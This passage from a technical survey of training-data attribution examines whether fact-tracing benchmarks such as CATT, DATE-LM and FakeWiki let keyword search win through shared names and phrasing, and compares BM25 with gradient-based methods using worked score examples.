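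The names in this test are real, so the benefit of the negative log-odds loss doesn't depend on invented ones. This supports using planted facts as a diagnostic tool, since a weakness that Yu and colleagues found with made-up functions also affected the tracing of natural facts. As with the influence function described earlier, part of the larger effect was not specific to the 50 facts. With the new loss, removing the examples TRAK selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by about 12 points, compared with 4 points under its usual scoring. TRAK found nearly twice as many supporting examples with the new loss as before, but BM25 found about three times as many as this improved version.

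## Do templates and machine-written documents add a second shortcut?

A query can share phrases with its planted source as well as a name, because researchers usually generate planted documents from a template or with a language model and often generate the queries in a similar way. BM25 scores the words in these phrases as it scores names, giving a shared word more weight if few other documents contain it.

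### One invented fact in three phrasings

Suppose the query is "Zorvane traces its origins to Paris", where Zorvane is the invented company from before, and the source contains the same sentence. The phrase "traces its origins to" helps BM25 find the source if few other documents use it. In a collection of one million documents, with "traces" in 5,000 and "origins" in 10,000, the two words add 5.3 and 4.6 to the source's score.

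Now suppose the researchers write the whole collection from this template, so the source is ranked against "Citroën traces its origins to Paris" and a million similar sentences. "Traces" and "origins" then have a weight of zero, and only the name and the answer affect the ranking.

Finally, suppose there is no template, but one language model writes both the document and the question. It describes Zorvane as a "trailblazing" company in the document and repeats the adjective in a question about where the company comes from. If 2,000 documents contain "trailblazing", the shared word adds 6.2 to the source's score.

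The table leaves out common words such as "its". The last column covers the case where the source uses an alias for the company, so the name no longer matches.

| Phrasing | Weight of the shared phrasing | Source's score | Source's score with an alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the query and its source share the template | 9.9 | 26.0 | 13.8 |
| Every document shares the template | 0 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
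| One model repeats a distinctive word | 6.2 | 22.3 | 10.1 |

The source ranks first in all three cases when the name is present, and the phrasing changes only the size of its lead. When an alias replaces the name, the result depends on the phrasing. A rare template or a distinctive word still puts the source first, but if every document shares the template, the source ties with the 20,000 documents that mention Paris.

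A template can also mislead BM25 if the competitors use it and the source doesn't. The source "Paris is the birthplace of the Zorvane company" scores 16.1 for this query, while "Citroën traces its origins to Paris" scores 13.8 in a collection where the template is rare. If the source used an alias for Zorvane, it would score well below the Citroën sentence. The distractors in CATT expose methods to this problem by copying the query's template.

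Words that a language model uses habitually are a weaker cue than a word it uses in only one document. If one model writes the whole collection, its habitual words appear everywhere and lose their weight. Using several models can restore some of that weight. If three models each write a third of the documents, a word that only one of them uses has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1. Ten such words would add almost as much as the name "Zorvane", but they would point to a third of the collection rather than to one source.

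### An early paraphrase test

In 2024, *FASTTRACK* measured how much BM25 depends on wording. It took 100 queries from FTRACE-TREx, the natural-fact benchmark, and searched a pool of 10,000 sentences that included all their sources. It then paraphrased the queries with an open-source model and searched again.

| Results examined | Precision, original queries | Precision, paraphrased queries | Recall, original queries | Recall, paraphrased queries |
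|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Precision fell by about a quarter at each cutoff. These are natural facts, so BM25's reliance on wording isn't limited to planted documents. But a paraphrasing model can change names as well as the words around them, and the test doesn't separate the two effects, so the drop is only an upper limit on the loss from phrasing alone.

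BM25 also kept most of its performance on the paraphrased queries. Its top result was correct for 62% of them, compared with 19% for TracIn on the original queries.

*FASTTRACK* reports a different weakness in TracIn, which missed those fill-in-the-blank examples that state the right fact but hide a different part of it than the query does. Even two identical texts can have unrelated gradients if the model has to predict different words in them. TracIn also favoured sentences with the same hidden word as the query. For a query about the Comptroller of Maryland, its second result was a list of states where something "is found", with "Maryland" hidden. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't measure how much TracIn's score changes when the question changes.

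Another test in the same paper used natural text from VitaminC, a dataset of claims and evidence built from Wikipedia revisions. One version of a passage may support a claim while another contradicts it, so both names and phrasing can match the wrong document. One claim was that a company called Alloy Digital reached more than 100 million visitors a month through its network. BM25's top result supported the claim with a figure of 221 million, but its second result used almost the same words to give a figure of 95 million, which contradicts it.

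BM25's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.55 on this dataset. *FASTTRACK*'s method scored 0.91 by having a language model judge whether each candidate supported the claim. The passages therefore contained enough information to find most of the sources, but BM25 missed much of it by matching only on word overlap.

Like the original results on FTRACE-TREx, these experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

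### How TrackStar discounts a shared template

Templated queries can distort an influence function even if no training document uses the template. If all queries have similar phrasing, part of each query's gradient reflects the phrasing rather than the fact. The curvature correction can then amplify that part, because it gives more weight to gradient directions that are rare in the training data, and the template may be rare there.

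Chang and colleagues address this in TrackStar by measuring curvature on the queries as well as on the training data, then mixing the two:

mixed curvature = λ × curvature on queries + (1 − λ) × curvature on training data

C4 required a larger λ than Wikipedia sentences did because its longer passages tend to have larger gradients, which would otherwise dominate the mixture.

As a simplified example of what the mixture changes, suppose that a template and a name each have their own direction in the model's parameters, and that both directions have a curvature of 0.01 on the training data. An influence function that uses only this curvature gives each a weight of 1/0.01, or 100. The template occurs in every query, so let its curvature on the queries be 1. With λ = 0.9, its mixed curvature is 0.901 and its weight drops to 1.1. If the name occurs in one query out of 100, its curvature on the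 queries is 0.01 and its weight stays at 100.

The correction therefore reduces the influence of phrasing that most queries share, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a rare name and does little about phrasing specific to one type of fact. With 97 templates, as in Chang and colleagues' test, each template's wording would occur in about 1% of the queries and would keep its full weight in this example.

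TrackStar's scores on Chang and colleagues' natural facts include this correction, but its scores on CATT do not. Yu and colleagues measured curvature only on the training documents, although all their function queries have the form "The output of … is". The full correction might improve TrackStar's poor results with distractors, since the distractors copy the phrasing that the correction would discount. Comparing TrackStar's scores on the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the correction's effect, because the models, documents and facts also differ.

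### How recent benchmarks control wording

CATT controls the wording of its function documents through its instructions to Claude, which writes them. Yu and colleagues requested each document separately and rotated through the seven genres, so the first seven documents about any function cover every genre. The prompt required at least two ways of presenting the fact, such as prose and a table, and asked for varied headings and sentence structure. A script rejected documents that broke the main rules and had Claude try again, up to four times.

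The ban covers the phrase "the output of" but not its separate words, so a document can still have a table column headed "Output", which BM25 would count as a match. This probably matters little, since the word is likely to occur in documents about many functions.

Two other features limit CATT more. One model wrote all the documents, and every function query uses the same template. The benchmark therefore can't show how much a method depends on that model's style or how results would change with other wordings of the question.

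The writing model wrote much less of the sorting-rule documents. Claude wrote only the sentence that states the rule, in 28 versions for each category of object, and a second call checked that each version gave the right outcome. A script added the rest of each document: a title from one of five templates, eight worked cases, and fixed sentences before and after the rule. Documents about the same rule differ in title, the order of the cases, the noun for the object and the wording of the rule, but all contain the same eight cases.

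Yu and colleagues made the queries differ from this text by using new nouns and new combinations of properties. For example, one query asks about a "valise", while the luggage documents mention only suitcases, bags and satchels. But the query describes the valise as torn, heavy and not locked, with a red strap, and the documents use these same words.

No other rule uses this set of words, so they identify the source much as a name would. With 50 rules and 50 documents per rule, each of the five words "torn", "heavy", "locked", "red" and "strap" should occur in one document out of 50, which gives it a weight of 3.9. Before any bonus for repetition, the five words together add 19.6, more than "Zorvane" adds in a collection of a million documents. The names of the two queues, Cedar and Birch, add nothing because they occur in every document. BM25 therefore needed neither an invented name nor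 a shared sentence template to reach perfect recall on the sorting rules.

The fixed layout may affect gradient-based methods differently. A model soon learns to predict text that appears in every document, and the factor 1 − p then shrinks that text's gradient. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the nouns for the object scored highest with the ordinary loss, because they vary between documents and are harder to predict, and the correct document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the negative log-odds loss, the words for the outcome scored highest and the document rose to 12th.

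Three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, wrote the articles in FakeWiki, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. All three received the same instructions to write a formal article of up to 500 words with invented details, so the articles may still share a structure and tone.

Li and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, using a cutoff of 0.85 for Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short word sequences that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Two articles of equal length could share up to about 92% of their sequences without reaching the cutoff, so the filter removes near-copies but leaves articles with looser similarities of style.

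The benchmark adds two more types of supporting document to weaken the link between question and source. Paraphrases restate the article in different words, and "retro-generated" documents start from the answers to the questions and place those facts in a new context. However, the model that writes the questions is given the original article. Its prompt limits each question to 20 words and each answer to five, but has no instruction to avoid the article's names or phrases. A distinctive word can therefore pass from the article to the question, as "trailblazing" did in the Zorvane example.

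Li and colleagues trace answers from a model trained on the articles, so the answers may also repeat phrases that the model memorised. A match on such a phrase is partly legitimate evidence, because it comes from what the model learned. But it can make the test easier than it would be if the model worded the fact differently from the articles.

None of these designs isolates the effect of having the same model write both the documents and the questions. Researchers could do so by having a second model write questions about the same documents. If BM25 did better on the questions from the model that wrote the documents, the difference would measure this effect.

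### Do keyword search and gradients follow the same cue?

If gradient-based methods relied mainly on shared words, as BM25 does, they should rank documents in a similar order to BM25. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth tested this kind of agreement for 12 methods. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets, then compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. Four of the datasets cover instruction following, mathematics, code and reading comprehension, and the fifth comes from a fact-tracing benchmark.

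Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. One test took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method matched words and the other compared text embeddings, so keyword search paired with a gradient method never did.

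Schoenegger and Roth also compared the five documents that each method ranked as most similar to a given document. For BM25 and unmodified gradients, they picked out the document in each dataset whose two lists agreed most. Even these lists shared only one document out of five on four of the datasets, and two out of five on mathematics. With 1,000 documents to choose from, about 25 would have lists that overlap by chance, so the best cases on those four datasets are no better than random. By comparison, gradients and a text-embedding model shared four out of five in the best case from the fact-tracing data.

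Many of the training examples begin with similar instructions or ask the model to adopt a persona, and BM25 often grouped examples because they shared this template text, even when the tasks were unrelated. Gradients more often grouped examples by what the model had to do, such as refusing a harmful request. They sometimes grouped examples by format too, such as answers in the code data that consisted of a code block with no introduction.

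This part of the study relies on the researchers' reading of 60 comparisons. Their version of BM25 also differs from an ordinary search because it treats two documents as similar if BM25 links them to the same other documents. A template that appears in hundreds of examples gives all of them similar links, so this version may exaggerate the effect of templates. It also compares whole training examples, whereas a fact-tracing query is usually one short sentence.

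The results are good evidence that gradient-based methods are not just a more computationally intensive form of keyword search. The evidence about invented names is weaker, because these datasets contain no planted names, and a name that occurs in five documents out of 1,000 could put those five at the top of both rankings while barely changing the overall agreement. The distractor test in CATT addresses names more directly, and there most gradient-based methods failed to use a name that BM25 used easily.

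### Measuring overlap and name leakage

Research on search engines offers a way to measure how much wording a query shares with its source. Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIQ-IR*, trained a search model for queries that describe a hidden property of a document, such as its writing style or an opinion it only implies. They had a language model write training queries for existing documents and told it to avoid names and rare words from the text. They then checked whether it had obeyed, using three measures:

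- Word overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the words of the query and those of the document.
- Query coverage is the share of the query's words that also occur in the document.
- The entity-leak rate measures how often names or years from the document appear in the query.

The first two measures ignore common function words and any word of three letters or fewer. The table compares the machine-written queries with the official queries from the benchmark that Abdalla and colleagues used to test their model.

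| Type of document | Word overlap, machine / official | Query coverage, machine / official | Entity leaks, machine / official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on Twitter | 1.6% / 0.2% | 3.6% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 7.0% / 6.6% | 9.7% / 8.1% | 5.7% / 9.1% |
| Prose by various authors | 2.1% / 5.4% | 10.5% / 10.6% | 3.0% / 50.9% |
| Hearings in the US Congress | 4.3% / 3.0% | 35.9% / 10.2% | 6.4% / 9.8% |

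The 50.9% for prose is a special case because the official queries there are themselves prose passages, names included. For Congress, word overlap was only 4.3%, because a long passage contains many words that a short query doesn't, yet more than a third of the query's words came from the passage, so one measure isn't enough. The Congress figures also show that a model told to avoid a document's wording may still reuse it.

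These rates would need some changes for fact tracing. The first two measures count only words made of letters, so they would skip CATT's function symbols, which appear in the released files as strings such as "B07". The entity check looks for capital letters but ignores the first word of a sentence, so it would miss "Zorvane" in "Zorvane was founded in Paris".

Researchers would also have to measure the competing documents. For the query "Zorvane was founded in Paris", the source "Paris is the birthplace of the Zorvane company" has a word overlap of 40% and a query coverage of 67%. The competing document "Citroën was founded in Paris" has a higher overlap, 50%, and the same coverage. BM25 would still rank the source far ahead because it gives extra weight to rare words such as "Zorvane", which neither measure does. A more useful figure would be the difference between the source's overlap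 and that of its closest competitor, with rare words weighted as in BM25 and names counted separately from other words.

Fact-tracing benchmarks don't seem to report such figures for both planted and natural text, although someone may have calculated them elsewhere. FTRACE-TREx and FTRACE-Synth are an obvious place to start, because they have the same basic structure and FTRACE-Synth's two phrasings per relation make matching templates easy to count.

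The rates for natural facts are a better target for a planted benchmark than zero. A search for writing in a certain style doesn't need names, but a question about where Zorvane was founded has to identify the company somehow, and questions about real companies normally name them too. A planted benchmark that matched the natural rates would give BM25 about as much help from names and phrasing as real text does.

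## Do redesigned benchmarks remove the shortcut?

Two recent benchmarks try to make it harder to find sources by matching text. DATE-LM, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, replaces real answers with wrong ones. FakeWiki, from Li and colleagues, keeps invented names but adds misleading documents and disguised questions. Simple text matching scored below more elaborate methods on both. But neither benchmark measures how much names help. DATE-LM's sources don't state the fact in the query, and the FakeWiki experiments leave out the comparisons that would isolate the name's effect.

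### How DATE-LM alters its facts

The researchers started with short factual prompts from ROME, a project on editing what language models know. They chose 20 answers at random, such as Italy and opera, and collected prompts with those answers. They set aside a tenth of the prompts as possible queries. In half of the remaining prompts for each answer, they replaced the answer with a wrong one, always the same. For instance, they changed Italy to Canada, so one training example reads "Caciocavallo was created in the country of Canada". (The paper's list of swaps gives the opposite direction for each pair, but its worked example and the published data suggest that the columns are reversed.)

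Adding 3,000 irrelevant facts brought the training set to 5,473 examples. The other 2,473 concern the 20 chosen answers, with about 124 examples per answer, about 62 of them altered.

Models trained on this data began to apply the swaps to new subjects. Llama 3.1 8B gave the swapped answer to 44% of the held-out prompts, compared with 2% when its training data left out these facts. The smaller models did so less often. A prompt became a query for a model only if that model gave the swapped answer in all five runs, which left few queries. The data's Hugging Face page, *Counterfact* by PerAsperaAd, lists 66 for Pythia-1b, 36 for Llama 3.2 1B and 115 for Llama 3.1 8B.

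The table shows recall@50 followed by MRR. DataInf is an influence function that approximates the curvature correction more quickly. Neither DataInf nor EK-FAC could scale to the 8B model.

| Method | Pythia-1b | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.83 |
| Internal representations | 0.38 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.30 |
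| Gradient similarity, scaled to equal length | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
| LESS | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.99 |
| DataInf | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.79 | not run |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.88 | not run |

Gradient-based methods had higher recall than BM25 in every case except unscaled gradient similarity on the 8B model. Internal representations, one of the simpler baselines, also beat BM25 on all three models and came within 0.001 of the best recall on the 8B model. *DATE-LM*'s conclusion that gradient-based methods consistently outperform the simpler baselines is therefore too strong.

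### DATE-LM's sources share a swap, not a fact

The paper illustrates the task with the training example about caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, and a query about where Pietro Ferrero died. The two texts have different subjects and relations. They share only the answer, Canada, which replaces Italy in both.

Each record in the published data contains the prompt, the answer used in training, the real answer, its replacement, a label for irrelevant facts and an identifier. No field links a query to particular training examples, so its sources are presumably all the examples with the same swap.

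No training document contains the claim that Ferrero died in Canada, whereas the queries in FTRACE-TREx do have supporting documents. The model produced that answer by extending a substitution pattern, so DATE-LM tests whether a method can trace the pattern. That would be useful for finding systematic errors in training data, but it is a different task from tracing a single fact.

The design removes the subject's name as a clue, because the sources are about other subjects. But BM25's lower recall could have other causes, including the number of sources. Each query has about 62 sources and the ranking has 50 places, so even a perfect method would have an average recall of about 0.8. When the same researchers reran FTRACE, each query had 10 sources for the same 50 places. BM25's recall of 0.24 to 0.31 on the altered answers means about 15 to 19 correct results in the top 50, compared with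 8 or 9 in the FTRACE rerun. Its MRR is similar in the two tests, at 0.68 to 0.83 here and 0.68 to 0.85 on FTRACE.

The answers are also less distinctive than they seem. Both Italy and Australia become Canada, so about half of the altered examples that end in "Canada" are wrong for a query about the Italian swap. A method that found all these examples and ranked them randomly would put about 25 of the 62 sources in the top 50, for a recall of 0.40. Goaltender and quarterback replace each other, so the altered examples for one have the same answer as the unaltered examples for the other.

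Phrasing can also cause BM25 to rank the wrong examples highly. Hugging Face's *counterfact tracing*, a dataset of similar prompts, includes templates such as "The mother tongue of … is", which fit many people. An example with the query's template but a different answer can therefore share more words with the query than a true source does.

### Why gradients can detect a swap

A gradient can contain information about a swap that the text does not. At the model's output, the gradient has one entry for each word the model could predict. Yu and colleagues derive that each entry is the model's probability for that word, minus 1 if the word actually comes next. The gradient therefore reflects the probabilities the model gave to other words, as well as which word came next.

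Suppose the model gives "Canada" a probability of 0.5 and "Italy" 0.4 for the Ferrero query. The main entries in the gradient are then −0.5 for Canada and 0.4 for Italy. The table compares this gradient with those of three training examples, after scaling them to the same length and ignoring words with very small probabilities.

| Training example that ends in "Canada" | Main entries in its gradient | Similarity to the query |
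|---|---|---|
| Real answer is Italy | Canada −0.5, Italy 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Real answer is Canada | Canada −0.1 | 0.78 |
| Real answer is Australia | Canada −0.5, Australia 0.4 | 0.61 |

BM25 gives all three examples the same credit for "Canada", and "Italy" appears in none of the texts. The gradients still differ between the swaps because the model's original prediction partly remains. A full gradient also depends on the words before the answer, so the real differences may be smaller. But the example shows how gradient-based methods could do well on DATE-LM without being better at connecting a named subject to a document about it.

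*DATE-LM* also reports a test in which researchers removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each chosen answer, then retrained the models. The three retrained models still gave the swapped answer to 18%, 22% and 27% of the queries when BM25's choices were removed, compared with 13%, 10% and 1% when those of scaled gradient similarity were removed. Scaled gradient similarity therefore found examples that contributed more to the swapped answers, especially in the 8B model.

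The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The test used only queries for which the original models had given the swapped answer. It removed at most 200 of about 1,240 altered examples, yet most of the swapped answers disappeared, whichever method chose the examples to remove. Like the retraining test on FTRACE, it had no control that removed random examples, so retraining alone may have changed many of those answers.

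### What FakeWiki adds

FakeWiki is closer to ordinary fact tracing because its questions ask about facts in particular articles. Li and colleagues generated five short questions for each of its 3,537 invented articles. They also made the variants described earlier: paraphrases, articles written from the facts the questions ask about, and anti-documents, which keep the subject's name and most of the wording but not the answers.

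Each question was asked plainly and in four disguised forms. One form replaces many of the question's words, another puts it in a role-play setting, a third surrounds it with irrelevant text, and the fourth asks it indirectly. Nine language models were trained on the articles and then answered the questions. The tracing methods were then used to look for the source of each response.

Li and colleagues' main method is a small neural network that learns to rank documents. They trained it on responses paired with their correct sources and with wrong documents, including anti-documents. They used 80% of the articles for training and the rest for testing. They also tested SteerFuse, which combines text embeddings with the language model's internal representations and needs no such training.

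The table gives recall@10 as a percentage, averaged over the nine models. The "best text retriever" is whichever of 11 retrieval baselines did best for each model and type of question.

| Type of question | Best text retriever | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
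| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that plain questions make tracing look more reliable than it is, and that a trained ranker can recover evidence that general-purpose retrievers miss. Scores do fall sharply when the questions change. But the trained ranker does almost as badly as the retrievers on indirect questions, and there is a large difference between models that can't be seen in the averages.

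### Where the trained ranker's lead comes from

Most of the ranker's lead on plain questions comes from four models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On these, the best text retriever averages 40% and the ranker 77%. On the other five, the retriever averages 69% and the ranker again averages 77%. On TinyLlama, the smallest model, the retriever scores 77.1% and the ranker 78.2%.

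The retrievers' weakness on the four models is puzzling. When given the question and the response, MiniLM, a text-embedding model, has a recall of 61% to 77% on the other five models but only 29% to 41% on these four. BGE, another embedding model, receives the same text, and its recall stays between 33% and 44% on all nine. If the four models' responses were harder to trace, BGE's recall should have dropped too. SteerFuse uses MiniLM's scores, yet it reaches 58% to 77% on the four models. A difference in how the researchers ran MiniLM could explain this pattern, though the paper doesn't mention one.

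The same four models also account for the paper's finding that gains are largest on larger models. On disguised questions, the trained ranker averages 46% both for these four models and for the other five. The gain is larger for the four because the best retriever averages only 26% for them, compared with 38% for the others. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the larger models' internal representations contain more information about sources.

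The ranker's lead also depends on the metric. It is better at getting a source into the top ten, but no better at putting one first. For the five models where MiniLM works well, the ranker's average recall@1 on plain questions is 48.3%, and the best retriever's is 48.4%.

### The missing baselines

Of the 11 baselines, eight use general-purpose text embeddings, one uses embeddings adapted to the benchmark, and two use MinHash, which estimates overall word overlap. None is BM25 or a gradient-based method, and the appendix doesn't add any. Li and colleagues set gradient-based methods aside because they address a different question, about the effects of training.

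MinHash had a recall@10 of 0.5% or less in every test, probably because the responses were much shorter than their sources. Suppose a response has five words, all of which appear in a source with 300 distinct words. Their overlap is 5/300, or 1.7%. An unrelated article of the same size that shares two common words with the response has an overlap of 0.7%. MinHash estimates overlap from a limited sample of hashed values. A sample of 128 values, a common choice, would produce on average about two matches for the source and one for the unrelated article, so chance would largely decide the ranking. Matches are even rarer when MinHash compares sequences of several words instead of single words.

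BM25 doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't heavily penalise a document for words that aren't in the query. If FakeWiki has one variant of each kind per article, it contains about 14,000 documents, and an invented name that occurs in three of them would have a rarity weight of about 8.5. The plain questions would normally contain such a name, so BM25 could do far better than MinHash and perhaps better than the embeddings.

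The choice of baselines has already changed the best reported average. In another version of their abstract, Li and colleagues compare seven retrievers instead of 11, and the best average is 35.0% instead of 37.3%. FakeWiki therefore shows that certain text embeddings struggle with disguised questions. It does not show whether keyword search also struggles or whether gradient-based methods would do better.

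### Did the models learn the facts?

Li and colleagues don't report how many questions the FakeWiki models answered correctly. In most planted-fact studies, researchers check this before tracing. The models were trained for only three passes over the text, so they may not have learned every detail the questions cover.

The trained ranker's scores don't establish whether the redesigned benchmarks remove the shortcut. On plain questions, its recall@10 is between 76.5% and 78.2% for all nine models, which range from about one to eight billion parameters. The scores should vary more if they depended mainly on what each model had learned, whereas the questions are the same for every model. The ranker can use an embedding of the question and response, and this feature alone reaches a recall in the high seventies on plain questions. A method could find many of the right articles by searching for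 the question's subject, even if the model's answer were wrong.

Recall may be low on indirect questions because the tracing methods fail without the usual names and phrases, or because the language model misunderstands the question and gives an answer that has no source in the corpus. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect answers would help distinguish these causes.

Disguising a question can also move a cue instead of removing it. When Li and colleagues replaced words in the questions, MiniLM's recall using only the response rose for eight of the nine models, including from 13% to 61% for Llama 3.2 3B. The disguised prompts apparently include a key to the replaced words, so the models may have decoded the question and repeated its original words in their responses. A retriever using only the response would then have access to the name that the disguise had hidden.

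### Problems with the answer key

The anti-documents may have taught the models some of their answers. Li and colleagues describe the training text as the original articles and their variants, among which they list anti-documents. They exclude the questions and answers but don't mention excluding anti-documents.

Suppose the original article says Zorvane was founded in Paris and its anti-document changes this to Rome. If a model that has read both answers "Rome", it probably learned that from the anti-document. The benchmark would still count the Paris article as the correct source and the anti-document as a wrong one. An anti-document that only deletes the fact would not cause this error, but the instructions also allowed the writing model to change facts. Estimating how often this happened would require the models' answers.

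The articles written from the question facts have the opposite problem, because the benchmark counts them as sources even though they may not state the fact. The instructions ask for an article on an unrelated topic that includes the meaning of each answer exactly once, perhaps as a synonym or a pun, but they don't require the article to name the subject of the question. If the answer is "Paris", an article about beekeeping that mentions "the City of Light" in a footnote could satisfy the instructions without mentioning Zorvane, and a model couldn't learn from it where Zorvane was founded.

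These articles are unlikely to lower a method's score, however, because any valid variant in the top ten counts as a success. A method that finds the original article by its name gets full credit even if it misses the paraphrase and the disguised version. The paper doesn't break down its results by variant, so readers can't tell whether the methods ever found a source without help from its name or wording.

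The anti-documents also have a limited effect, because recall@10 doesn't penalise a method for ranking one of them just above the source. Recall@1 does, but the paper doesn't report how many of the errors at rank one were anti-documents. The trained ranker may also have learned to recognise anti-documents by their style, such as gaps where facts are missing, without comparing them with the response. Testing it on anti-documents written by a different model would help rule this out.

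### Which cue does each control weaken?

A tracing method can match a query to its source through the subject's name, the phrasing or the answer. Most controls weaken only one or two of these cues, so the method can still use the others.

Yu and colleagues designed the distractors in CATT to expose methods that rely on superficial text overlap, but the distractors had little effect on BM25 because they name a different function. If a distractor lacks the invented name, a method can still use that name as a shortcut, however closely the distractor resembles the query in other ways.

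Yu and colleagues didn't write distractors for their sorting rules because each rule uses its own set of words, which made a clear overlap hard to construct. BM25 uses those same words to find the right rule.

The table summarises the effect of each control on the three cues.

| Control | Benchmark | Name | Phrasing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several written forms of each name | FTRACE-Synth | Weaker | Unchanged | Weaker, because answers are also names |
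| Paraphrased documents | FakeWiki | Usually unchanged | Weaker | Usually unchanged |
| Answers hidden in an article on another topic | FakeWiki | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Weaker |
| Distractors that copy the query's format and answer | CATT | Unchanged | Weaker | Weaker |
| Anti-documents that share the name | FakeWiki | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Swapped real answers | DATE-LM | Removed, along with the fact | Weaker | Shared, but less distinctive |
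| Indirect questions | FakeWiki | Weaker if the question omits it | Weaker | Unchanged if the model answers correctly |

Scores for the earlier query "Zorvane was founded in Paris", computed with the same BM25 weights as before, show how much the type of distractor matters.

| Document | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zorvane was founded in Paris | Original source | 20.9 |
| Zorvane was founded in secret | Anti-document | 17.0 |
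| Paris is the birthplace of the Zorvane company | Paraphrased source | 16.1 |
| Citroën was founded in Paris | Distractor with a different name | 8.7 |

The Citroën distractor ranks below both sources. The anti-document outranks the paraphrase, so BM25 would choose the wrong document if the paraphrase were the only source. The original still outranks the anti-document because it also contains the answer. If the query were only "Where was Zorvane founded?", the two would tie. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* makes the same point about citations, where word overlap can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it.

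How well an anti-document controls for names also depends on how many documents share the name. In FakeWiki, the name still narrows thousands of documents down to a few, most of which may be valid sources. *HELEA* (2026) uses a stricter control in entity alignment, the task of matching records about the same thing in two databases. In one of its test sets, 99% of the deliberately difficult wrong candidates have exactly the same name as the right one, and in another all of them do, so a method has to use other information to choose between them.

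Even this would leave the answer as a cue in fact tracing. A method that looks for the Zorvane document containing "Paris" would pass a test with any number of Zorvane documents that don't mention the city. The test would expose this shortcut only if some distractors contained both the name and the answer without stating the fact, like the earlier sentence "Zorvane was sued in Paris". None of the controls in the table deliberately adds such distractors.
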